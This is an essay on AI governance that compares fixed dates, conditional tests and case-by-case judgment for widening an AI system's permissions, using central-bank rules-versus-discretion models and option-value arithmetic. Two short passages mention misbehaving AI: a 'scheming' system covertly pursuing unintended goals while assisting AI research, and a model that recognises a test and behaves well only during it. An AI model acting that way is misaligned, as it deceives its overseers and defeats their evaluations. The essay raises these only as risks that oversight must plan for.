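# Fixed Schedules or Case-by-Case Decisions for Expanding an AI System's Permissions

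## Dates, conditions and judgment: what is being compared

After training a powerful AI system, a company still has to decide how much to let the system do, and when. It can open the system to more users, let it act with less supervision (for instance, by working through a long software job without anyone approving each command), or use it for AI research, where it helps build its own successor. A permission step is any such increase in what an AI system may do or who may use it. The developer usually decides whether to take a step, though a government may forbid it, delay it or ask to approve it first.

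Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, changed who could use one line of its models several times in 2026. In April it sent a preview of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to about 150 organisations (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026). In June it released a version with extra safeguards to the public and a less restricted one to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By November it was inviting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

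A developer could lay out a sequence like this in advance as a list of dates, tie each step to a test that the model has to pass, or do neither and consider each step when the time seems right. These options differ in several separate ways, which a simple contrast between firm commitments and flexibility would obscure.

### What a system can do and what it may do

A permission step can leave the model itself unchanged. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos runs with some of those safeguards lifted.

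Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil have built a procedure on this distinction. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal) on two five-level scales, one for what it is technically able to do and one for how much autonomy the company allows it. The autonomy rating can be lower than the capability rating but not higher. One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can run the whole repair from a stated goal, which is level four, but the company holds it to level three, where a person approves the consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt downstream data. A second system helps engineers who review some 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice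 of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Gaps of this kind seem to be common. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study in which Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. New users of the company's coding agent let it run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and they grant it more freedom as they gain experience. These users are expanding the agent's permissions in small steps, mostly without a written rule.

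An agent's capability can also rise while its written permissions stay the same. If a company lets an agent edit the company's code and then upgrades the model, the permission is unchanged, but a more capable agent now holds it. Anyone who plans only the permission steps will miss that change.

An expansion of permissions is easiest to overlook when it happens inside the developer, because no product launch marks it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and argues that the most advanced systems will be used there first. By September 2026, Claude was "leading" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, by the company's own measure (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Outsiders depend on published figures to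 notice such changes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how computing power is allocated.

### Three forms and two questions

A calendar schedule expands permissions in steps, on dates or at intervals fixed in advance. For example, the system might open to a thousand users in March and to everyone in September. A conditional schedule is also fixed in advance, but it grants or withholds each step according to a stated test or event. The September release might require that outside testers first spend 200 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, and fail. In a case-by-case decision, someone judges the step when it comes up, with no rule set beforehand, on whatever evidence exists by then.

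Dates, conditions and judgment differ in whether the decider fixes the rule in advance and whether the outcome depends on evidence that arrives later. These are separate questions, so a single scale from rigid to flexible can't capture both.

| Form | Rule fixed in advance? | Outcome depends on later evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar schedule | Yes | No |
| Conditional schedule | Yes | Yes, on the evidence the rule names |
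| Case-by-case decision | No | Yes, on anything the decider chooses to weigh |

The conditional schedule gets a yes in both columns. Whoever adopts one has made a precommitment, meaning a limit on their own later choices by promise, law or delegation, and the result still varies with what the tests show. So "precommitted" and "adaptive" are not opposites, and an argument against fixed dates is not yet an argument for leaving everything to judgment. (The table leaves out a fourth combination, no and no. A company that rushes out a release in a panic over a rival's launch has neither followed a plan nor looked at evidence about its own system. Nobody recommends this, but case-by-case decisions can decay into it.)

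Both answers come in degrees. A conditional schedule responds only to evidence that its drafters thought to name. If it limits how much help a model may give with biological weapons, and the model shows an alarming ability in another area, the scheduled expansion still goes ahead. Some schedules are also more fixed than others, since a company can rewrite its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

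A commitment containing the word "if" is not necessarily a conditional schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is a belief held by the people who would do the stopping, and nobody else can check whether they hold it, so in practice the decision is made case by case. A condition can bind people only if those who disagree about the decision can agree on whether the condition has occurred.

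### What a date can mean

Dates also cause confusion, because a date in a plan can mean at least three things. It can be a not-before date, which rules out taking the step earlier but doesn't guarantee that it will ever happen. It can be a deadline for deciding, by which someone must answer yes or no. Or it can be a promise that the step will happen.

Suppose a developer has named 1 March for letting a model work unsupervised, but on that day the safety tests are half finished and the early results look worrying. If the date was a not-before date, testing can simply continue. But a not-before date doesn't hold back an unsafe system on 2 March, and if the tests had come back clean in January, users would have waited two months for no reason. If the date was a deadline, someone now has to rule on half the evidence. If they don't, a slow reviewer lets the model through where silence counts as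 approval, or can block a good model by never replying where silence counts as refusal. If the date was a promise, the developer must either take the step against the evidence or break its word, which will make people trust its next date less.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would adopt an experimental waiting period of 14 days between the end of training of any model that advances the frontier and the model's first use in research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's pledge that during those days "we will not apply that model to research" of this kind. This is a not-before date, counted from an event rather than set on a calendar. The pledge as quoted names no test for the company to run during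 the wait, and on day 15 the company may choose to proceed or keep waiting.

Häggström objects that the wait is too short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he now thinks the offer amounts to slowing down to 85. Amodei calls it only a "first small step". The more basic gap, it seems to me, is that the offer doesn't specify what anyone has to find out before the wait ends, and extending it to six months in the same form wouldn't change that.

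A target is weaker than any of the three. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the target date was 1 January 2027, the company had "moderate confidence" of success, and it finished on 6 October 2026. A target date like this is a forecast that puts some of the company's reputation at risk, and it would have been unwise to rely on it to promise customers a permission step in January.

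### Four cases that are hard to sort

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal published online, would have a regulator raise the maximum size of training runs each 1 January, but postpone the next rise if no model of the current size passes evaluation. This is a conditional schedule with an earliest date for each rise, though it looks like a calendar schedule.

A policy of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place" is also a conditional schedule, but an incomplete one, because it sets a requirement for the step and leaves the developer free to refuse the step even when Y is ready. The requirement may also not be firm. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' dangerous capabilities to safeguards, as a voluntary framework, and three versions took effect between late April and early July 2026.

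When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). About 20 partners got access this way before the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). The government ran tests before the wide release, but a decision informed by tests is still case-by-case unless a rule written beforehand makes the results decisive.

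The last case is the developer that says it intends to extend a system's freedom as trust grows. Zheng and colleagues write that a company may move an agent up a level as "operational confidence grows", and Anthropic said in June that it intended to widen access to Mythos 5 "soon". Both statements give a direction but no date or test, so each step is left to a case-by-case decision. Anthropic opened applications more widely within five months, but it could have taken two years without contradicting anything it had said. If the company wrote down what would count as trust and who would measure it, its intention would become a conditional schedule.

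### What can be taken back

How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the step. Often they can. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can cut off a customer. Zheng and colleagues designed their scheme so that the company can move the drilling-data agent from level three back to level two, where it only recommends repairs, without reassessing its capability. Such a reversal loses some work and may anger a customer.

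A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, because people who have downloaded them can copy and run them indefinitely. Theft has the same effect, though the developer never decided to release them. Lotz reported that securing the weights was one of the two main reasons Amodei gave for delaying the start of training on Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

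Withdrawing a permission also does not undo harm already done. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes to code people can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. They also observe that reversibility falls as allowed autonomy rises. If that holds generally, the last steps in a sequence will tend to be the hardest to undo, and a developer that handled the early steps by granting permissions and withdrawing them when things went badly cannot count on that method later.

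Permission to do AI research is only partly reversible. A developer can take a model off research work, but the code it wrote and the experiments it chose have already shaped its successor. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could unknowingly give such work to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company could easily revoke the permission, but it would still have to work out what the system had affected.

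Refusing an expansion of permissions is usually easier to reverse than granting one, since a developer can grant in June what it refused in March. But the delay also does harm, because a hospital whose security staff cannot use the best model for those three months has weaker defences.

### Choosing between the forms

Which form suits a given step depends mostly on four questions. One is whether the decider's incentives will change between making the plan and reaching the step. A developer may sincerely intend in January to wait for more testing, then find in June that a rival is about to launch. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The more such pressure a decider can foresee, the stronger the case for fixing the rule early.

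But the choice also depends on how much people will learn in the meantime. If they will learn a great deal, a date chosen today ignores most of the evidence that will exist when it arrives. A fixed date does no harm if little new evidence is coming, because waiting to judge would gain nothing.

Test results are also noisy. A test that clears one unsafe system in ten, for example, is a poor trigger for automatically expanding permissions, and a worse one if the developer may repeat the test until the model passes. A person weighing the evidence can discount a suspicious result, but a conditional schedule allows this only if its rules provide for it. A calendar schedule avoids the problem because it doesn't use the test.

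Finally, the three approaches can be gamed in different ways. When the condition is a known test, a developer can train a model to do well on it, and a model that recognises the test may behave well while it lasts. When a person decides case by case, applicants can lobby that person. A fixed date is harder to manipulate because nobody can make it arrive sooner, but its arrival gives no information about whether the system is safe.

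For the most capable AI systems, the first two questions lead to opposite conclusions. Competition is a reason to fix the rule early, but the evidence changes quickly, which is a reason to wait. A conditional schedule may resolve this conflict, but it depends more than the other forms on tests that are accurate and hard to game.

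## Why a decision-maker may later break a good plan

A developer can resolve in January to wait for more testing, then launch in June without it, even if it is sincere and well informed. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that is best today is not the one its maker will want to follow later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analyzed this problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, even economists who dislike rules now argue within Kydland and Prescott's framework.

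### Houses on a flood plain

In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. The government says it won't build any flood defences. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the government would never face the choice. But they can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. The country ends up paying for flood defences that a law against building there would have made unnecessary, even though nobody miscalculated.

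Kydland and Prescott stress that the failure "is not due to myopia". The officials who approve the levees may weigh every future consequence correctly, but they leave out the effect of their decision on whether people build, because by then people have already built. The original announcement was made entirely to influence that choice.

The paper also states the point mathematically in a two-period model. A government choosing in the second period balances the costs and benefits that remain. The calculation for the best first-period plan includes an extra term, which is how much the second-period policy changes what people do in the first period, multiplied by how much that change matters. The plan and the later choice agree if this term is zero, either because people don't respond to the policy they expect or because their response makes no difference. So the argument applies only if other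 people act in the first period based on the policy they expect in the second.

Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, everyone else gains if the government lets them copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would soon see fewer inventions.

### The inflation game

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) applied the idea to a central bank in a model simple enough to work by hand. Firms and workers set wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so 1 percent of unexpected inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. Inflation does harm whether or not people expect it.

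With convenient numbers, society's loss in a year is:

loss = ½ × inflation² − 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

A lower loss is better, and a negative loss is a gain. If the bank chooses freely each year, it has to take expected inflation as given, because people have already signed their contracts. At the margin, more inflation does harm equal to the current rate and brings a benefit of 2, so the bank raises inflation to 2 whatever the public expects. But the public can work this out too, so it expects 2. The inflation then surprises nobody and creates no extra jobs, and society's loss is ½ × 4 = 2.

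| | Bank delivers 0 | Bank delivers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public expects 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Public expects 2 | 4 | 2 |

A binding promise of zero inflation gives a loss of 0, compared with 2 without the promise. If the public believes the promise and the bank breaks it, the loss falls to −2. Barro and Gordon call the difference between keeping and breaking the promise the temptation, which is 2 here. The bank does better by delivering inflation of 2 in both rows of the table, so an unenforced promise of zero isn't believable. The worst outcome, a loss of 4, comes when the bank holds inflation at zero and nobody expected it to. Firms have then granted pay rises to match price rises that never arrive, and they cut jobs.

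When the benefit of surprise inflation varies, the best promise is a conditional schedule rather than a fixed number. Suppose the benefit is 1 in ordinary years and 3 in bad ones, equally often, and the bank learns which kind of year it is only after people have formed their expectations. In Barro and Gordon's formula, the best rule then sets inflation at −1 in ordinary years and 1 in bad years. Inflation averages zero, so people expect zero, and the bank can still help in an emergency. The average loss is −0.5, compared with 0 for a fixed promise of zero and 1.5 for a bank that chooses freely. In ordinary years the bank must accept falling prices and some lost jobs, which Barro and Gordon describe as an investment in credibility that brings benefits in bad years.

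### Does the argument carry over to AI?

For precommitment to help in the way it helps the central bank, three things have to be true:

- When the moment comes to choose, the decider's incentives differ from those it had when planning.
- Other people act beforehand on what they expect the decider to do.
- The decider can make the promise hold.

Money already spent creates time inconsistency only if somebody else relied on the promise. A company might promise to shelve a model if it proves dangerous, then spend $1 billion training it. When training ends, the billion is gone either way, release costs little, and the company expects $3 billion in sales. The company could have foreseen all of this when it made the promise, even though its incentives seem to have changed. But a government might have allowed the training run because of that promise. Once the run is over, the company already has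 what it wanted from the promise, much as a country that promised patents has its inventions once the inventors have done their work.

Investors fit the inflation model better. If they expect a June launch, they lend and buy shares on that basis, and a company that holds the AI system back disappoints them. It is then in the position of a central bank that delivers zero inflation when the public expects 2 percent. If the company had convinced its investors in January that it would wait for the tests, waiting in June would hurt the company less.

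Safety teams plan around an expected date too. A team that expects management to launch on 1 June regardless of test results has little reason to begin a test that runs until August. By 1 June it has results only from quick tests, which show nothing alarming, so launching looks reasonable. If the team had believed the launch would wait for the slow test, it could have started that test in January. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens at AI companies, but it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

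The closest parallel to the flood plain case probably involves a developer's customers. Suppose a developer says it will not let its agent work unsupervised until the agent passes a demanding test. A hospital group expects the developer to give way, so it doesn't replace departing staff who check the agent's work. The agent then does poorly on the test. Refusing permission would now leave wards short-staffed, so the developer may decide that granting it with a few extra safeguards does less harm. If the hospital group had believed the developer would refuse, it would have kept enough staff to check the agent's work.

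Competition is harder to explain this way. A competitor's launch changes a company's incentives between January and June. But if the company knew in January that it would want to launch early whatever its rivals did, waiting was never its better plan. A promise to wait that binds only that company may just give the market to its rivals. Precommitment helps against a rival only if the rival knows about it. If a competitor is hurrying because it expects the company to abandon its waiting period, a believable promise to wait might slow both of them down, but it might also encourage the competitor to take the lead.

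A promise is more likely to hold if people would notice a breach. Statistical offices publish inflation figures, so the public soon learns whether the central bank kept its promise. A developer's internal use of a model is much less visible, so a promise about it is easier to break.

### Where the analogy is weak

Short-sightedness alone can also lead to an early launch. McCallum (2010) argues for independent central banks on this basis in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*. When a central bank loosens policy, output and jobs pick up within two or three months, but the upward pressure on inflation takes a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore loosen too much, even if nobody forms expectations about the policy. AI deployment often has this timing, since revenue begins at launch and misuse or accidents may come much later.

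The distinction matters because the remedies differ.

| Problem | Why the developer launches too early | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Others have already acted on the launch they expected, so refusing now costs more | A promise that others believe before they act |
| Short-sightedness | It gives this year's revenue too much weight and later harm too little | A decider with a longer horizon |
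| Racing | It expects rivals to launch whatever it does | An agreement that binds the rivals as well |

A difference in aims weakens the analogy more than the other differences do. In the inflation game, the bank has the same aims as the public. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result appears even in a society of identical households, where nobody has anyone to exploit. The bank would willingly give up its discretion, because discretion brings no benefit once the public anticipates how the bank will use it. A developer that launches early keeps the revenue even if everyone expected the launch, and strangers bear much of the risk. This conflict of interest may be a good reason for a government to restrain developers, but it gives a developer much less reason to restrain itself than a central bank has in Barro and Gordon's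 model.

Time inconsistency is a reason for AI developers to commit in advance mainly when customers, investors, staff or regulators act early on what they expect the developer to do. Otherwise, the case for a fixed rule has to rest on the risk that the developer will be short-sighted, race competitors or have a conflict of interest.

### Can the decider simply decline?

Some economists doubt that the temptation is much of a problem even for central banks. McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a bank without any binding commitment need not behave as the model predicts. It chooses separately how strongly to respond to recessions and how much inflation to create on average, so it can respond flexibly and keep the average low. Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, similarly argued that central bankers understand that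 surprise inflation brings no lasting benefit and can choose not to attempt it.

The table above gives a rough idea of how much the bank loses by declining. If the public expects 2 and the bank delivers 0 anyway, the loss this year is 4 instead of 2. If this convinces the public to expect 0 from then on, the loss in every later year is 2 lower. Any bank that counts a loss next year as more than half as bad as the same loss today should then deliver 0.

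But the public may take longer than a year to be convinced. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, when US inflation was high, and set out to lower it. Bernanke (2004), in *What Have We Learned Since October 1979?*, notes that Volcker's appointment undoubtedly raised the Fed's credibility, but that disinflation still came with a minor recession in 1980 and a deep one in 1981–82. Americans remembered the 1970s too well to change their inflation expectations quickly. Volcker did resist the temptation, as McCallum and Blinder would say a central banker can, but the economy suffered badly because of his predecessors' record.

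Amodei's decision to put off Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks suggests that an AI company's leaders can also resist competitive pressure. But customers and safety teams have to predict such restraint before it happens, and they will base their predictions on what the company did last time.

### Reputation in place of a rule

Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one year, during which people expect inflation of 2. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 2 now and loses it 2 next year. Because a loss next year counts somewhat less than a loss today, the bank would break that promise.

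A bank can credibly make a less ambitious promise, because it gains less by breaking it. If *q* is the weight the bank gives today to a loss next year, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 2 × (1 − *q*) / (1 + *q*). For a patient bank with *q* = 0.9, that is about 0.1, close to the ideal. With *q* = 0.5, it is about 0.67. This partly justifies modest commitments such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. A promise to wait six months would do more if the company kept it, but the company would also gain far more by breaking it.

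A bank can keep stronger promises if the public would distrust it for longer after it cheats. If the public withheld its trust for two years, a bank with *q* = 0.9 would lose about 3.4 by cheating, against a gain of 2, and could keep a promise of zero inflation. Barro and Gordon note, however, that inflation also depends on events outside the bank's control. The public will then sometimes punish a bank that kept its word, so the best punishment is probably not endless.

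Reputation also fails if everyone knows which year is the last. The bank has no future trust to lose in that year, so it cheats. The public foresees this and expects inflation of 2 in that year regardless, which leaves the bank nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Few AI companies have a known final year, but one that expects the next generation of models to settle the market permanently, or fears running out of money before then, is in much the same position. Barro and Gordon make a similar point about wars, during which they expect *q* to be low and inflation high. Reputation least restrains a developer that thinks the current decision matters more than all the later ones.

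### Handing the decision to someone more cautious

A society can also choose a different decision-maker instead of binding the current one with a rule. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives "too large" a weight to stabilizing inflation relative to employment. The public believes this banker's promises because the banker has little wish to break them. In the numerical example, with the benefit of a surprise back at a steady 2, a banker who gives inflation five times the weight that society does chooses inflation of 0.4 instead of 2, and society's loss falls from 2 to 0.08.

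A banker who puts extra weight on inflation responds poorly to emergencies. Rogoff found that employment varies more than it should when large shocks hit, and that the ideal extra weight is "large, but finite". The example with ordinary and bad years shows the same pattern. A banker with five times society's aversion to inflation achieves an average loss of −0.1, slightly better than the zero from a fixed promise. A more extreme banker does worse, because inflation hardly changes when a response would help most. The varying rule is still much better, at −0.5, but someone has to write and enforce it.

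Bernanke also points out that the public has to infer a new central banker's preferences from their decisions, so the banker may tighten policy more than the economy needs in order to look tough. A safety committee that can block permission steps could likewise refuse a harmless one to prove its independence.

Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 to change the banker's incentives instead, with a penalty that rises with inflation. In the example, a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation leads the banker to choose −1 in ordinary years and 1 in bad ones, which is the best rule. Bernanke treats the contract as a metaphor for clear targets and public accountability. The nearest real attempt he mentions, a New Zealand plan to dismiss the governor if inflation strayed too far from its target, never became law. McCallum argues in *Two Fallacies* that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem, because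 the government has to impose the penalty and may want surprise inflation as much as the bank did. An AI company's board that promises to dismiss a chief executive for launching too early may have the same problem, since the board also answers to the investors who wanted the launch.

Rogoff's proposal combines a cautious decision-maker with protection from people who want a different decision. A safety committee's caution adds little credibility if the chief executive can replace its members in the week before a launch.

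### Does delegation work?

Central banks provide the evidence. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. On that reading, countries with independent banks had lower inflation with no visible harm to these other measures, a better result than Rogoff's theory would predict.

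Data from sixteen countries can't establish what caused low inflation, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that such studies may find only the immediate cause and miss the underlying one. For instance, a public that hates inflation might elect governments that both keep it low and set up independent central banks. The report also questions how researchers score legal arrangements and how they mix data from periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

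Reforms offer a better test because they allow a comparison of the same country before and after. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that central bank independence was associated with falling inflation mainly in countries with intermediate limits on their politicians' power. Where the limits were already strong, as in Britain, inflation was low before the reform and had little room to fall. Where they were weak, politicians could usually ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy. Even where inflation fell, the effect of independence is hard to isolate, because governments often grant it as part of a wider package against inflation. Argentina, for example, had pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, and inflation was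 already falling. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions.

They also report a "seesaw effect", in which government spending tended to rise in the countries where independence seemed to reduce inflation, possibly because politicians who had lost one way to please supporters turned to another. This evidence is less robust than the result on inflation. Still, when an AI company gives a cautious committee control of public releases, it may be worth checking whether management then expands the model's use inside the company, where the committee has no say.

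Later work gives more support for a causal effect. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, find that greater central bank independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. They use instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in independence that inflation did not cause. Unlike most earlier studies, they find that the long-run effect is larger in developing countries. The method depends on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole correlation to national attitudes towards inflation.

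Governments can also take back a central bank's independence. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count of 35 reforms after 2016 that increased independence and 7 that reduced it. In a study of 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, Romelli (2025) finds that reforms do more for monetary discipline in countries that have not reversed earlier ones, and that larger reforms take ten years to have their full effect. A developer that sets up an independent safety committee this year will want people to trust the committee at the next launch, but that trust may take longer to build.

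## What is lost by deciding before the evidence is in

A rule fixed early can protect deciders from later temptation, but unless it provides for new information, it also stops them from using what they learn in the meantime. Economists worked out how to value that lost chance in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) considers land that could be either preserved or developed. People can still turn a wild valley into a reservoir next year, but they can't undo the change once they have made it. If they will know more next year about what the valley is worth, preserving it for now has a value beyond the valley's own benefits. Henry made the same argument independently in 1974. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) likewise states that the prospect of better information strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development.

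This extra value is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as its three conditions. If any of them is missing, waiting gains nothing. Option value doesn't depend on the decider disliking risk, and the example below counts gains and losses at their expected value.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is safe with probability 0.8. Expanding its permissions by one step now brings a benefit of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 20 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A developer that had to make a final decision today would go ahead.

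Waiting one period for a perfect test would reduce the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 8 and keep an unsafe one from ever getting the permission. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is 2.4 more than that of acting now. The test avoids an expected loss of 4 by removing a one-in-five chance of losing 20, and the delay reduces the expected benefit by 1.6.

The whole gain from waiting comes from being able to act on the test result. A calendar schedule that grants the step next period, whatever the test shows, is worth only 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4. That is worse than acting today, because the developer delays the step without using the result. A conditional schedule that grants the step only if the system passes is worth the full 6.4, as much as a case-by-case decision based on the same test. Option value is therefore a much stronger argument against fixing the outcome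 early than against fixing the rule early.

The gain shrinks if the test takes longer or gives wrong results, either by clearing an unsafe system (a false pass) or by blocking a safe one (a false alarm).

| Choice | Expected value | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4.0 | – |
| Wait one period, perfect test | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Wait one period, 10% false passes | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Wait one period, 10% false passes and 10% false alarms | 5.4 | 1.4 |
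| Wait two periods, perfect test | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait three periods, perfect test | 3.2 | −0.8 |

A test that never flags a safe system stops being worth waiting for once it passes 60 percent of unsafe systems as safe. If the test instead flags a quarter of safe systems and passes a quarter of unsafe ones, waiting is worth 3.8, slightly less than acting now.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the developer's initial confidence. If the system were 95 percent likely to be safe, acting now would be worth 8.5 and waiting for the perfect test 7.6. The two are equal at about 91 percent, and below that waiting is better. At 50 percent, acting now would lose 5 on average, so a developer with no test should refuse the step, while one with the test can expect to gain 4.

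The loss of 20 represents irreversible harm. Suppose the developer could instead run the test while people used the system and withdraw the permission if the system proved unsafe, limiting the loss to 5. Granting the permission now would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, which is more than waiting is worth. In this example, waiting is better only if an unsafe system would cause a loss of more than 8 before the developer could withdraw the permission.

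### Evidence that comes only from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann calls "independent learning". Some evidence about AI systems arrives this way. Outside testers can attack a model's safeguards while the model is still restricted, and researchers can improve their methods for inspecting it. Other evidence comes only from use. Laboratory tests will not show very well how an accounts department behaves after an agent has been right 200 times in a row and people have stopped checking its work.

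If evidence comes only from use, waiting only causes delay, and a small, reversible permission step can do better. Suppose the developer opens the system to a tenth of its users for one period. If the system is safe, the developer gets a tenth of that period's benefit, 0.2, and then the remaining 8. If it is unsafe and the trial reveals this, the loss is 2 instead of 20. The trial is worth 0.8 × 8.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.16, nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test.

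This assumes that the trial is far more informative than its size would suggest. If a trial with a tenth of the users has only a one in ten chance of revealing the danger, and the developer expands access whenever it sees nothing wrong, the trial is worth 2.92, less than opening the system to everyone at once. To break even, the trial needs a 40 percent chance of revealing the danger. That chance depends mostly on how common the failure is. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing among 3,000 users. For a fault that affects one in a million, the chance is 0.3 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing about it from a trial in which nothing goes wrong.

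### Models of technology adoption

Economists have built these considerations into models of how fast society should adopt AI, and they reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which gradual adoption is best. The economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. After two years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after five years to 2 percent. A sector should switch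 once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The sectors where misuse would do the least damage therefore switch first. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption speeds up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that society should eventually adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, for two reasons. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement means a disaster would do more harm. Faster growth also places more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Early on, the extra output from a better technology can outweigh both effects. The result also requires that the damage exceed the technology's benefits, so that society would want to abandon it after a disaster.

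In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes tailored to each sector can correct this. If a regulator can't tailor them, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. This amounts to a conditional schedule for each of those sectors.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that learning proceeds at the same pace whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They defend this simplification because people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes this assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Gans compares this with "lab learning", where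 evidence arrives regardless of use. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best first-period adoption rate.

| | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist, if learning could change the decision |
| Evidence comes from the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

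An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

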